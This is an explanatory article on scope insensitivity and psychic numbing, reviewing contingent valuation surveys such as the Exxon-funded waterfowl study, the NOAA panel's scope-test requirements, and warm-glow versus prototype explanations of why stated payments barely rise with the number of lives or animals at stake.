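# Scope insensitivity and psychic numbing in judgments about large numbers of lives

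## What are scope insensitivity and psychic numbing?

Scope insensitivity, or scope neglect, is the tendency to value a good or a harm with little or no regard for its size. Psychic numbing is the weakening of feeling and concern as the number of victims grows. Both terms describe a mismatch between the size of a problem and the strength of people's response to it.

The usual illustration of scope insensitivity is a survey in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). It asked three separate groups what they would pay to stop migratory waterfowl from dying in waste-oil ponds. The number of birds was 2,000 for one group, 20,000 for another and 200,000 for the third. The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in every group. The mean offer per bird therefore fell from four cents in the first group to less than a twentieth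 of a cent in the third.

### Four claims about large numbers

The claim that people respond too little to large numbers of lives can mean at least four things: that the value people place on saving lives does not rise with the number at all; that it rises, but by less and less; that a fixed number of lives counts for less when more lives are at risk; or that concern falls as the number of victims grows. Writers often treat these as the same claim, although each needs its own evidence.

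All four depart from a benchmark. If every life has equal value, then saving N lives is worth N times as much as saving one, and a graph of value against lives saved is a straight line. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (2007) sets out this benchmark and notes that one can also defend a curve that bends upward, because very large losses threaten the survival of a whole community. Whether people who depart from both are making a mistake is a separate question.

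The table gives values for the curves, with the value of saving one life set to 1. The columns show the number of lives saved, except in the fixed-rescue row, where they show the number of people at risk.

| Curve | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value for every life | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diminishing (power law, exponent 0.32) | 1 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
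| Fixed rescue of one life, if only the proportion counts | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Declining (Slovic's sketch has no scale) | 1 | below 1 | lower | near 0 |

The bird survey is the standard example of the flat curve, because the mean payment was only 10% higher for a hundred times as many birds. But presumably nobody would pay $80 to save no birds, so the curve must rise somewhere below 2,000. The three groups' answers may show only the far end of a curve that rises early and then levels off.

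Psychologists use the term "diminishing sensitivity" to mean that value keeps rising with the number of lives, but each further life adds less than the one before. The idea comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on the strength of a stimulus. In the 19th century, E. H. Weber found that the smallest change people can notice is a fixed percentage of the existing stimulus. Gustav Fechner built on this to propose a logarithmic law, in which every tenfold increase in the stimulus adds the same amount of sensation. S. S. Stevens later found that a power law fitted better, p ∝ s^β, where s is the physical magnitude, p is the perceived magnitude and β is usually below 1. With β = 0.5, a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright.

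The same formula can describe responses to deaths. Dyer and Kolic (2020), in *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic*, cite an experiment by Summers and colleagues in which an exponent of 0.32 best fitted people's sensitivity to war deaths. At that exponent, a war must kill almost nine times as many people for the response to be twice as strong. With the same exponent, people who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds would pay about $350 to save 200,000, so the actual answers rose even less than this exponent predicts. The curve flattens but never turns down, so someone whose values follow it may hardly feel the difference between saving 87 lives and saving 88, to take Slovic's example, but still prefers to save 88.

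Psychophysical numbing, in the strict sense, means that people value saving a fixed number of lives less as the total number at risk grows. In a 1997 experiment that Slovic describes, respondents named the smallest number of lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 (60%) when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 (34%) when 290,000 were at risk. This suggests that respondents were weighing both the number of lives saved and the proportion.

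Diminishing sensitivity can produce this result by itself. Suppose the badness of a disaster grows with the square root of the number of deaths. Saving 9,000 people when 15,000 are at risk then reduces the badness from √15,000 to √6,000, a drop of about 45 units. Saving 9,000 when 290,000 are at risk reduces it by about 8 units.

Another possible source, unrelated to the size of the disaster, is that percentages are easier to judge than counts. Slovic and three colleagues found that students gave more support to an airport-safety measure that would save 98% of 150 lives than to one that would save 150 lives. 98% is clearly close to the top of its scale, but it is harder to judge how good saving 150 lives is with nothing to compare it to. Even a measure that would save 85% of the 150 drew more support than the one that would save them all.

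The most drastic claim is that concern falls as the number of victims grows, which researchers call compassion fade. Slovic proposes a curve in which feeling is strongest for a single victim, begins to decline at two, and collapses at some larger number. He proposed it because a diminishing curve, in which each additional death adds less concern, could not explain indifference to genocide. On that curve, people would respond strongly to the first deaths and sustain that response as the toll rose. His evidence for a decline came from donation experiments with one, two and eight children, far fewer victims than in a genocide, and he wrote that the account needed further testing.

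One dataset can contain more than one of these patterns. Dyer and Kolic analyzed about 20 million tweets about Covid-19 from 12 countries between March and June 2020. Attention to death rose with national death rates, but by less and less as the rates increased, and emotional words became rarer as daily cases and deaths rose. Dyer and Kolic interpret their results as psychophysical numbing. However, nobody was valuing a fixed number of lives against a larger total, and the decline in emotion over three months may also be habituation.

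### How researchers test for these patterns

Economists usually measure value as willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to obtain a good or prevent a harm. Someone who would pay at most $25 to protect wild ducks has a willingness to pay of $25. For a loss, *Contingent Valuation* gives the corresponding measure as willingness to accept, the least a person would take as compensation. The appropriate measure depends on who holds the right to the good. In contingent valuation, researchers survey people about what they would pay for a good that has no market price, such as the ducks' survival.

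A scope test checks whether people state a higher value when researchers offer more of the good. In an external test, separate groups price each quantity, such as 2,000 birds for one group and 200,000 for another. In an internal test, the same people price both. The external test is more demanding because nothing reminds respondents that the quantity could have been different. Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird survey, argued in his 2010 foreword to Desvousges and colleagues that external tests require a rigor that markets do not, because shoppers can see the alternatives.

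Psychologists also distinguish separate evaluation, in which a person judges an option alone, from joint evaluation, in which a person judges it side by side with another. People's preferences can reverse between the two. Slovic recounts experiments by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, who asked people to contribute to the treatment of either one sick child or a group of eight. The sum needed was the same in both cases, but people who saw a single child gave far more than people who saw the group. When people instead had to choose between one of the children and the other seven, 69% chose the seven.

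This affects how to interpret almost all the research in this field. Someone who gives less to eight children than another person gives to one has not judged that eight children matter less, because the donor never compared the two. Outside the laboratory, people often judge one option alone and often have to compare several. A donor usually sees a charity's appeal on its own, while a health ministry with a fixed budget has to choose between programs.

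An internal test is not always a joint evaluation, because subjects can see all the versions without seeing them side by side. In *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997), some subjects compared risk scenarios directly, while others rated all of them one at a time, in random order and with other questions between the related ones.

To compare results across studies, researchers often report an effect size called d, which is the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small. In the bird survey, the means of the 2,000-bird and 200,000-bird groups differed by $8 and the standard deviation was roughly $177, so d is about 0.05.

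### Where the terms came from

"Psychic numbing" originally referred to a response to extreme trauma, not to how people judge large numbers. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima in the 1960s and published *Death in Life*, his book about them, in 1967. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023), he explained that people who undergo very great trauma either close down or open out, and that he called the closing down psychic numbing. *War Begets War* (Lifton, Crawford and Evangelista, 2025), an interview that appeared shortly after his death, defines it as "the inability or disinclination to feel" and lists it among the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder.

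Slovic adopted Lifton's term "psychic numbing" but applied it differently. He associates Lifton's version with rescue workers at Hiroshima, who could function only because they had turned off their feelings. His own version concerns people far from a disaster who read the death toll in the news. Numbing doesn't help these people function, and he argues that it leads to apathy. Later use of the terms is inconsistent. Dyer and Kolic credit Lifton with "psychophysical numbing", while Slovic credits him only with "psychic numbing" and also uses "psychophysical numbing" for the diminishing curve in general.

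The contrast between identified and statistical lives comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In a 1968 essay, which Jenni and Loewenstein quote, he imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas. Strangers would flood the post office with small change to save her. But if Massachusetts hospitals declined without a sales tax, and preventable deaths rose slightly as a result, hardly anyone would shed a tear or offer money. The same essay introduced the "value of a statistical life", the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in the risk of death, expressed per death prevented. According to Banzhaf's *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life* (2014), Schelling hoped to avoid the moral problems of pricing life by discussing risk instead of individual lives, but this only made them more complicated.

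Schelling's contrast became known as the identifiable-victim effect: people give more to a specific, described person than to people who appear only as a statistic. Identified and statistical victims differ in more than number. Jenni and Loewenstein listed four other differences: identified victims are more vivid, their deaths are usually certain unless somebody acts, they make up a large share of the group at risk, and the decision to help them comes after the accident. In their two studies, the victims' share of the group at risk mattered most. A child trapped in a well is one victim out of one, which makes the identifiable-victim effect similar to psychophysical numbing.

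Much of the vocabulary of scope tests comes from a legal dispute. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, and Exxon expected the authorities to seek damages that included nonuse value, the worth of a place or a species to people who never visit or use it, which only a survey could estimate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had already argued in 1986, on what Boyle calls weak empirical evidence, that answers to such surveys might not vary with the extent of the injury. Exxon funded the bird survey to examine the method's accuracy. The company had a stake in the outcome, though Boyle writes that it did not influence the choice of topics or the conduct of the studies. William Desvousges, the lead author, recalled in the 2010 edition that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. In 1993 an expert panel of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration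 cited the bird survey in its report and required a scope test, with independent samples, of any survey meant to measure nonuse value.

Slovic (2007) drew on these lines of work to help explain why governments and publics repeatedly fail to act against genocide. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered 800,000 people in about 100 days while the United Nations first cut its peacekeeping force and then sent reinforcements too late. Slovic acknowledged that political obstacles and physical risks also discourage intervention, but he argued that death tolls evoke too little feeling to overcome those obstacles, so laws and institutions must compel a response. He later reworked the argument into a chapter on international law, *Can International Law Stop Genocide When Our Moral Intuitions Fail Us* (Slovic, 2009).

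Language models learn from text that people wrote, and a system that learns its values from that text could also learn scope insensitivity and psychic numbing. It might then misjudge decisions that affect millions or billions of people.

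## Do people offer more money to protect more?

People often offer somewhat more money to protect more of something, but the increase can be tiny compared with how much more would be protected. Most of the evidence comes from contingent valuation surveys about wildlife, water and land, and only a little of it concerns human lives. Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether the problem is with the surveys or with the people who answer them.

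### How a contingent valuation survey works

The bird survey by Desvousges and colleagues went through the usual steps:

1. Researchers describe the good and what threatens it. The bird booklet explained what migratory waterfowl are and where they fly, and gave the number that had died in waste-oil ponds in 1989.
2. They propose a program that would prevent the harm. In this case it was a federal rule that would make owners cover their ponds with wire netting.
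3. They explain how people would pay. Oil companies would pass on the cost of the netting, so petroleum products and most other goods would become more expensive.
4. They ask for a value. Respondents had to think about their income, expenses and other uses for the money, then state "the most that your household would agree to pay each year" to save the birds.
5. They ask about reasons, attitudes and income, partly to identify invalid answers.

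The question in step 4 was open-ended, meaning that respondents named their own figure. Other surveys state a price and ask for a yes or no, as in a referendum. The format can greatly change the results. In a companion survey about oil spills, the same team found that 34% of people asked to pay $1,000 agreed, but only 3% of those who named their own figure offered that much.

Economists estimate the good's value to a whole country by multiplying the average answer by the number of households. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993), by the expert panel that advised the US government on these surveys, noted that averages of $20 to $50 were common. Across 100 million households, that comes to more than $1 billion.

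If the averages from the bird survey held for all 100 million households in the country, those households would together value 2,000 birds at $8 billion a year, or $4 million per bird, and 200,000 birds at $8.8 billion, or $44,000 per bird. If damages were based on these values, a company that killed 2,000 birds would owe almost as much as one that killed 200,000.

### Why the Exxon Valdez spill raised the stakes

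US law already allowed government trustees to claim damages for harm to natural resources. Under the Interior Department's 1986 rules, they could claim nonuse value only when they could not measure any use value, such as lost fishing. In 1989 a federal appeals court, in *Ohio v. Interior*, extended such claims to all cases where nonuse value could be measured reliably, but it did not define "reliably".

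The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground that same year. In 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which made oil companies liable for lost nonuse value as well. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write the regulations for assessing these damages, so it appointed the panel to advise on whether contingent valuation was reliable enough to use.

Both sides hired economists. Exxon paid for the bird survey, the companion survey on oil spills, and several of the other studies that critics of the method cite most often. The State of Alaska commissioned a survey of the damage led by the economist Richard Carson, who became one of the method's chief defenders. Kevin Boyle had first accepted a contract with the government's attorneys, and Exxon's lawyers had hired Gardner Brown of the University of Washington. Each professor preferred to work for the other side, so the parties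 let them swap.

Even the panel had a link to the dispute. In his preface to the 2010 edition of the bird study, William Desvousges recalls dealing with Kenneth Arrow on the economics of the spill and appears to count him as a member of Exxon's team. Arrow later co-chaired the panel. These connections are a reason to look closely at the designs and at reanalyses by the opposing side, though they do not make anyone's results wrong.

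### The bird and oil-spill surveys

Recruiters for the bird survey approached shoppers at two malls in the Atlanta area in May and June 1991. The researchers wanted people who were unlikely to hunt or watch these birds, so that their answers would mostly reflect nonuse value. They excluded full-time students and did not pay participants. Shoppers filled in the booklet themselves, which took 10 to 12 minutes on average. About 400 people completed each version, and the main analysis used 281 to 288 answers per version.

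The distributions of answers, not only the averages, were similar in the three groups. A rank-based test, which gives little weight to extreme answers, showed no significant difference between any two versions, even between 2,000 and 200,000 birds (p = 0.145).

The most common objection concerns the booklet's wording, which also described each number as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl in the flyway: "much less than 1 percent" for 2,000, "less than 1 percent" for 20,000 and "about 2 percent" for 200,000. The actual shares are about 0.02%, 0.2% and 2.4%. A shopper who relied on the verbal descriptions would have seen a small share in every version instead of a hundredfold difference. The researchers had included the percentages because people in focus groups for an earlier study often worked them out. Arrow and colleagues accepted that the descriptions might have made the programs look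 essentially the same, but they still thought the results gave serious reason to question whether the answers were rational.

The pretests suggest another explanation. Respondents often tried to estimate what the program would cost instead of what it was worth to them. A net costs the same however many birds it saves, so anyone who answered this way would give the same figure in all three versions. The researchers added a sentence to the questionnaire to prevent this, but some shoppers may still have estimated the cost.

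Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, argued that a few very high answers had obscured a real difference. Using data that Desvousges and colleagues had trimmed of extreme answers, he found that payments rose by about $8.50 for each percentage point of the bird population saved (p = 0.001). At that rate, people would pay about $17 more to save 2% of the population than the $47 they would pay to save almost none. However, the trimmed averages still did not rise at every step, and Carson conceded that the survey should probably count as evidence of insensitivity.

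David Schkade and John Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people and asked them to think aloud as they answered, with an interviewer in the room. The median offers were $25, $30 and $50 for the three numbers of birds. Schkade and Payne found no significant difference, but they didn't account for the order of the quantities in their test. When Carson did, the rise was significant at the 5% level. His estimate implies that people offered about twice as much to save 200,000 birds as to save 2,000.

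The oil-spill survey covered 1,607 shoppers at the same malls. Some valued local response centers that would prevent 90% of the damage from spills of less than 50,000 gallons. Others valued the same centers plus regional ones that would prevent 75% of the damage from larger spills. Among people who named their own figure, those valuing the smaller program offered more. Carson objected that the lower success rate for large spills confounded the comparison. But the larger program included the smaller one, so a lower success rate for the added part could justify paying little extra, but not paying less.

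### Wilderness, lakes and drinking water

Daniel McFadden and Gregory Leonard compared what people in four western US states would pay to protect a single wilderness area with what they would pay to protect all 57 in the region. Offers for all 57 were only 28% higher, a figure that popular accounts repeat. Another study in the same 1993 volume of Exxon-sponsored research, by Peter Diamond and colleagues, found a larger difference. According to Carson, people in that study offered an average of $28.54 to protect the Selway-Bitterroot wilderness and $78.90 to protect all 57 areas, which is 176% more. It is hard to call people insensitive to scope if they offer nearly three times as much. But Selway-Bitterroot makes up about a tenth of the total acreage, so a proportional offer for all 57 would have been about $285.

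Diamond and colleagues also had separate groups value three individual areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres. The groups' values did not differ significantly (p = 0.42), but the test again ignored the order of the sizes. When Carson and Flores included acreage in the analysis, payments rose with size (p = 0.01) and the data fitted a proportional response of about $42 per million acres. At that rate, all 57 areas would be worth more than $500. The survey questions differed too much for a strict comparison, but a response that looks proportional over a narrow range of sizes can fall far short of proportional over a wide one.

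The survey about Ontario lakes started the debate, although its evidence is much weaker than its reputation suggests. At a workshop in 1984, Daniel Kahneman presented a graph based on a short telephone survey of Toronto residents. It showed how much they would pay in higher taxes to preserve the fish in all of Ontario's lakes, or only in those of Muskoka, a small part of the province. Kahneman described the amount for all of Ontario as only slightly larger, but Carson read the values off the graph and found that it was 50% larger. Neither Kahneman's 1986 account nor his 1992 paper with Jack Knetsch included a statistical test.

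In a more detailed experiment in the 1992 paper, the order of the questions made a large difference. One group of 74 people offered an average of $122.64 for better rescue equipment and personnel. A second group first offered $151.60 for disaster preparedness, a broader category, and then allocated $74.65 of that to rescue equipment. A third group first offered $135.91 for environmental services in general, and allocated only $14.12 to rescue equipment. The groups offered similar amounts for whichever good came first, even though the broader goods were supposed to include the narrower ones.

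Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were paying for moral satisfaction rather than for the good itself. Carson replied that economic theory predicts most of the decline within the second and third groups, because someone who has just paid for a larger package has less money left and less need for its parts. He agreed that the similar opening offers looked like insensitivity, but the third group had little reason to think that "environmental services" included the disaster program the researchers described at length to the second group.

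Carson and Robert Mitchell asked people what they would pay to avoid a risk of death from chlorinated drinking water. When the risk rose from 0.004 to 2.43 annual deaths per 1,000 people, a factor of about 600, willingness to pay rose from $3.78 to $15.23, a factor of four. If each payment removed one person's entire risk for a year, people were offering about $945,000 per death prevented at the lower risk and about $6,300 at the higher one.

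The table compares these results. The last column gives the exponent of the power law that would connect the smaller and larger offers. An exponent of 1 means offers rise in proportion to the amount protected, and 0 means they do not rise.

| Survey | Increase in size | Increase in payment | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, mall shoppers (means) | 100 times | 1.1 times | 0.02 |
| Birds, thinking aloud (medians) | 100 times | 2 times | 0.15 |
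| Wilderness, McFadden and Leonard | 57 times (areas) | 1.28 times | 0.06 |
| Wilderness, Diamond and colleagues | about 10 times (acres) | 2.8 times | 0.44 |
| Ontario lakes, as Carson read the graph | not stated | 1.5 times | – |
| Risk of death from drinking water | about 600 times | 4 times | 0.22 |

Payments rose in every row, so none of these surveys produced a perfectly flat response. But none came close to a proportional response either.

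### What the NOAA panel required

Arrow and colleagues took scope seriously because they had few other ways to check survey answers. Nonuse value is not bought or sold, so economists cannot compare the answers with actual purchases. They can at least require the answers to be consistent with each other. The panel expected people to pay less for each additional bird as the number grew, but it could not see why someone who would pay $80 for the first 2,000 birds would pay nothing for the next 198,000.

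In its guidelines, the panel called for interviews with a random sample of the population, preferably face to face. It said interviewers should pose the question as a vote on a program with a stated cost, allow people to decline to answer, and ask why they voted as they did. They should also remind respondents of similar resources that remain undamaged and of other things they could spend the money on. The panel preferred asking what people would pay to prevent damage to asking what compensation they would accept, because the first question gives lower figures.

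The panel placed the burden of proof on the survey's designers and listed faults that would make the findings "unreliable", including "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult". It rejected an easy test of responsiveness, the internal test, in which surveyors ask each person about incidents of several sizes, because it could force the answers to be consistent without making them realistic.

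The bird survey would have failed these guidelines as a damage assessment because it used mall shoppers, self-completed booklets and open-ended questions. But the panel allowed weaker samples in preliminary experiments that look for order-of-magnitude differences, such as this comparison of 2,000 birds with 200,000.

The panel concluded that surveys following its guidelines could be "the starting point" for a court's assessment of damages, though it expected them to overstate what people would really pay. In one experiment on preserving the flow of two Montana rivers, more people agreed to contribute when the payment was hypothetical than when it was real, but those who agreed offered similar amounts. Boyle's foreword to the bird study cites a later review of 28 comparisons between hypothetical and cash payments, in which the median overstatement was 35%. Such exaggeration cannot by itself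 explain insensitivity to scope, because if everyone overstated by 35%, offers for small and large programs would rise in the same proportion.

### How large a rise is enough?

A survey passes a scope test if people offer more for the larger good and the difference is statistically significant. Passing therefore depends on the number of respondents as well as on their values. Offers in the bird survey varied so much that, with about 285 people per version, a difference had to reach roughly $29 to be significant. The actual difference was $8. With about 3,800 people per version, the same $8 difference would have been significant.

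Whether the response is "adequate" is a separate question, and answering it requires some idea of how much more people should offer. Carson argues that economic theory predicts only the direction of the change. Its size depends on people's tastes, their incomes and what else they already have. He also describes several ways a poor survey can hide people's response to scale. Respondents may doubt that the government will deliver a very large program, or see no difference between two programs that the researcher considers distinct. Suppose one group is asked to pay for a habitat that protects five endangered species, while another is told that the same purchase protects two of them. People in the second group may reason that buying the habitat will save all five, and offer the same amount.

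Studies pass scope tests more often than the famous examples suggest. In 1994 Diamond and Jerry Hausman wrote that the studies by Kahneman and by Exxon's researchers were the only quantitative tests they knew of. In a 1995 review, Carson found considerable evidence that people respond to scope, with those studies as the exceptions. He later counted more than 30 tests that used independent samples. Carson had an interest in defending the method, as his critics did in attacking it, but Diamond and Hausman's list of tests was plainly incomplete.

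Carson also rejected the claim that people offer about $30 for anything. Florida fishermen would pay an average of $0.65 for a plan to allow larger catches of pompano. Households would pay $275 for a very large improvement in national water quality, and people with rheumatoid arthritis would pay $5,000 for a treatment. These figures show that people distinguish between different goods, but not that they distinguish between 2,000 and 200,000 units of the same good.

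Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, asked whether responses to scope were an appropriate size, as well as whether studies passed a scope test. They examined studies that had included scope tests and concluded that only three provided enough information to judge the size of the response. If this conclusion is right, a long list of passed tests cannot settle the dispute, though the responses in the other studies were not necessarily too small.

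They favored the adding-up test. One group values the first part of a good, a second group values the rest, assuming it already has the first part, and a third group values the whole. The first two amounts should add up to the third. In the bird survey, people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. Those offers would pass the test only if people who knew that the first 2,000 were safe would pay just $8 to save another 198,000. The researchers did not ask anyone that question. The answer would help show whether people place little value on additional birds or ignored the number.

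Defenders of contingent valuation dispute both the test and its application. Carson had already criticized an earlier version of the test, by Diamond, arguing that it relied on strong assumptions about people's preferences that were unlikely to hold for environmental goods. Desvousges, Mathews and Train accepted that a 2009 survey by Chapman, Bishop and colleagues found a statistically significant response, but argued that the response was too small. In *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016), Chapman, Bishop and colleagues replied that this criticism was invalid because their critics had misinterpreted the study.

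Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, treats the problem as both economic and statistical significance. He links the renewed interest in adequacy to the BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill, some twenty years after the NOAA panel first used the word. As with the *Exxon Valdez*, a standard for judging surveys could affect the size of a damage claim.

The two sides still disagree. An OECD account reports that in 2012 Hausman called contingent valuation "hopeless", despite thousands of studies and wide use in policy. Many researchers have meanwhile moved to choice experiments, in which each respondent compares several options with different costs and different amounts of the good. Boyle notes that these surveys tend to find more sensitivity to scope than contingent valuation does, but may also overstate willingness to pay by more. As in any internal test,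 seeing the different amounts may itself make respondents more sensitive to scope.

### What carries over from birds to human lives

Of the surveys described here, only the one on drinking water measured how payments change with the risk of death. The rescue-equipment questions also concerned people's safety but did not state how many lives the equipment would save. The other surveys concerned birds, fish, oil damage or land. In a separate experiment, Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene found that a tenfold difference in the number of lives saved had no effect on what people would pay.

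The difference matters because a flat response to birds may be reasonable. Someone who cares about the survival of a species, and not about each animal, loses little when 200,000 of 8.5 million birds die. Arrow and colleagues similarly argued that if people value the diversity of species, even a considerable loss of birds may be no loss to them as long as no species is in danger. That defense does not work for human lives if each life has value of its own, because a large remaining population does not then make a thousand deaths a minor loss.

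Household budgets limit what people can offer to save either birds or humans. Someone who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds would have to pay $8,000 a year to save 200,000 at the same rate. A payment that rises slowly with the number of lives therefore does not prove that people value the additional lives less. Budgets are a less convincing explanation when the sums are small. In the drinking-water study, the higher offer was only $15.23, and most people could have paid more.

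But the drinking-water study varied the probability of death, so it is not direct evidence about how people respond to a growing number of victims. The risks were also very small, and people may have trouble telling one small probability from another even if they would readily distinguish one death from 600. This is a practical problem for governments, which use similar questions about small risks to set the value of a statistical life.

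## Are people paying for the good or for the satisfaction of giving?

People probably do offer some of the money in surveys for the satisfaction of giving. But that satisfaction cannot be the main reason their offers hardly grow with the number of birds or lives, because the same insensitivity appears when nobody is giving anything. A better explanation is that people judge a typical case, such as one dying bird, and give little thought to how many there are. Economists have also proposed explanations in which people respond sensibly, and some of these fit particular surveys.

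### The purchase of moral satisfaction

*Valuing public goods* (Kahneman and Knetsch, 1992) bases its argument partly on the rescue-equipment experiment, in which people valued the equipment far less after making an offer for a broader good. This is an embedding effect, in which the value people give a good depends on whether they consider it alone or as part of a larger package. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) cites a more extreme case from Kemp and Maxwell. People offered to pay $85 for protection from oil spills off Alaska when they considered it alone, but $0.29 when they began with an offer for a broader category and divided it up.

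Kahneman and Knetsch found that the sums people offered for different goods were highly correlated with judgments of how satisfying it would be to contribute. If people are buying moral satisfaction, and any good cause provides roughly the same amount of it, they will offer similar sums for a large program and a small one.

Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, showed 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum brief descriptions of public problems and possible remedies. Each visitor answered only one kind of question: how much they would pay, how satisfying a contribution would be, how strongly they supported the remedy, or how important the problem was. Across 37 problems, the ranking by average payment had a correlation of 0.84 with the ranking by satisfaction. This is weaker evidence than it looks that people pay for the satisfaction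 of giving, because the payment ranking also had a correlation of 0.84 with the ranking by political support and 0.76 with the ranking by importance. All four answers may simply reflect how much people care about the problem.

Two economists challenged Kahneman and Knetsch's paper in 1992, the year it appeared. V. Kerry Smith criticized its methods and argued that ordinary economic theory predicted some of the effects. Harrison published the other critique, *Valuing public goods with the contingent valuation method*. Critics of contingent valuation, including economists working for Exxon, still adopted the moral-satisfaction explanation.

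Nickerson (1995), in *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?*, pointed out that the experiment had produced two embedding effects, one in the similar opening offers and the other in the low values for goods that came later. An explanation of one effect may not explain the other.

### Why someone who values only the act of giving ignores scope

Kahneman and Knetsch linked moral satisfaction to warm glow, the satisfaction a giver gets from the act of giving, whatever the gift achieves. The economist James Andreoni had developed a model of warm glow to explain why people reduce their donations to a cause, but don't stop donating, once the government pays for it. Standard theory predicted that they would stop, because the cause would no longer need their money.

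Andreoni's model has three sources of well-being, or utility:

U = U(x, G, g)

Here x is the person's own consumption, G is the total amount of the public good, and g is the person's own gift. A gift reduces x, but it adds to G and also counts separately as g. Someone who cares only about x and G is a pure altruist, someone who cares only about x and g is a pure egoist, and someone who cares about all three is an impure altruist.

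Suppose a pure egoist gets a warm glow worth 5√g dollars from giving g dollars. The most this person would pay is $25, the amount at which the glow is worth exactly what the gift costs (g = 5√g). The number of birds is not in the equation, so the person would pay at most $25 whether the gift saved 2,000 birds or 200,000.

An impure altruist gets the same glow but also values the birds. If the program's results are worth $6 to this person, they would pay at most $36, because the glow from paying $36 is worth $30. If a program four times as large is worth $24 to them, they would pay at most $64. The payment still rises with the size of the program, but warm glow makes it rise by a factor of 1.8 instead of four.

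Bishop (2018), in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*, defends the surveys by arguing that warm glow could make a survey fail a scope test only if a large share of respondents were mainly egoists. He also argues that economists should count warm glow because the satisfaction of giving is a real benefit to the giver. That may be right for measuring the giver's welfare, but an egoist's $25 doesn't help a court determine how much worse it is to lose 200,000 birds than 2,000.

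Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, two critics of the surveys, suggested a different kind of satisfaction, in which people enjoy supporting one good cause after another at no cost because the payments are hypothetical. Bishop objects that this does not explain why people who had offered $136 for environmental services then assigned only $29 of it to disaster preparedness. If the good feelings cost nothing, people could have had more of them by naming a larger sum.

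Even a pure altruist might ignore the size of a program if they mistook the survey question for a request for a donation. A $25 donation might save the same number of birds whether 2,000 or 200,000 are in danger, so the total wouldn't matter. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, calls this the contribution hypothesis and describes a test he ran with Joshua Greene. They told subjects that the size of the program was fixed and that it would go ahead only if more than half of respondents were willing to pay their share of the cost. This ruled out the donation interpretation, but subjects became no more sensitive to quantity.

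### One oil-soaked bird

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade argued that a survey answer expresses an attitude, meaning how strongly a person likes or dislikes something, rather than the satisfaction of giving. In their account, people form this attitude by picturing a typical example, or prototype. Someone who reads about the oil ponds may imagine an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, then convert the strength of the feeling this evokes into dollars. The number of birds does not change the image, so it usually does not change the payment.

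Kahneman and colleagues connected this to experiments unrelated to good causes. People who had watched unpleasant films or held a hand in cold water largely ignored how long the experience lasted when they later judged it as a whole. Adding a period of milder pain at the end even made an episode seem less bad, although it contained more pain in total. Kahneman and colleagues argued that people judged these episodes by a typical moment, as they judged the oil ponds by a typical bird.

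The number can still matter if something draws attention to it and people can tell whether it is large or small. In unpublished research, Kahneman and Ritov told respondents about population declines of various sizes in species that ranged from popular to unpopular. They rated the importance of the problem or decided how much of a $40 contribution to an environmental fund to divert to the species. Both measures rose with the size of the decline, but by about the same amount for popular and unpopular species. If people had multiplied the value of an animal by the number lost, a larger decline would have added more for the species they valued more. They seem instead to have added the size of the loss to their other reasons for concern.

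This account works best when the things being valued are alike. For mixed lists, Kahneman and colleagues suggested that people may judge the whole by its most important item. They used this idea to criticize a study by Carson and his coauthors, in which people offered more to restore two birds and two fish in southern California than to restore the fish alone. Carson's team saw this as sensitivity to scope, but the birds were the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon, so people may have offered more because the birds were more popular than the fish, rather than because more animals would be restored.

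### Evidence for and against warm glow

The warm-glow and prototype explanations make different predictions:

| Situation | If people pay for warm glow | If people judge a typical case |
|---|---|---|
| They rate a problem's importance without paying | Ratings rise with the numbers | Ratings hardly rise |
| They buy something for themselves | Offers rise normally with quantity | Offers may still rise too little |
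| The number becomes easy to judge | Offers stay the same | Offers rise somewhat |
| They get little satisfaction from giving | Offers are more sensitive to scope | Offers are no more sensitive |

The evidence on the first two predictions favors the prototype explanation. Kahneman and Ritov found that ratings of importance and support were also insensitive to quantity, even though the raters were not giving anything. Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues asked people what they would pay for car-safety devices, which protect the buyer. Baron reports that tripling the reduction in injury risk raised the average offer by only about 20%.

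Embedding effects also occur when people spend real money. Ian Bateman and colleagues sold people restaurant vouchers for a main course, a dessert or both, and how much people valued part of the meal depended on whether they considered it alone. Jeremy Clark and Lana Friesen found the same inconsistency with bundles of orange juice, stationery and a disposable camera. The inconsistency disappeared when the bundles went to charity instead, which is the opposite of what we would expect if warm glow caused it.

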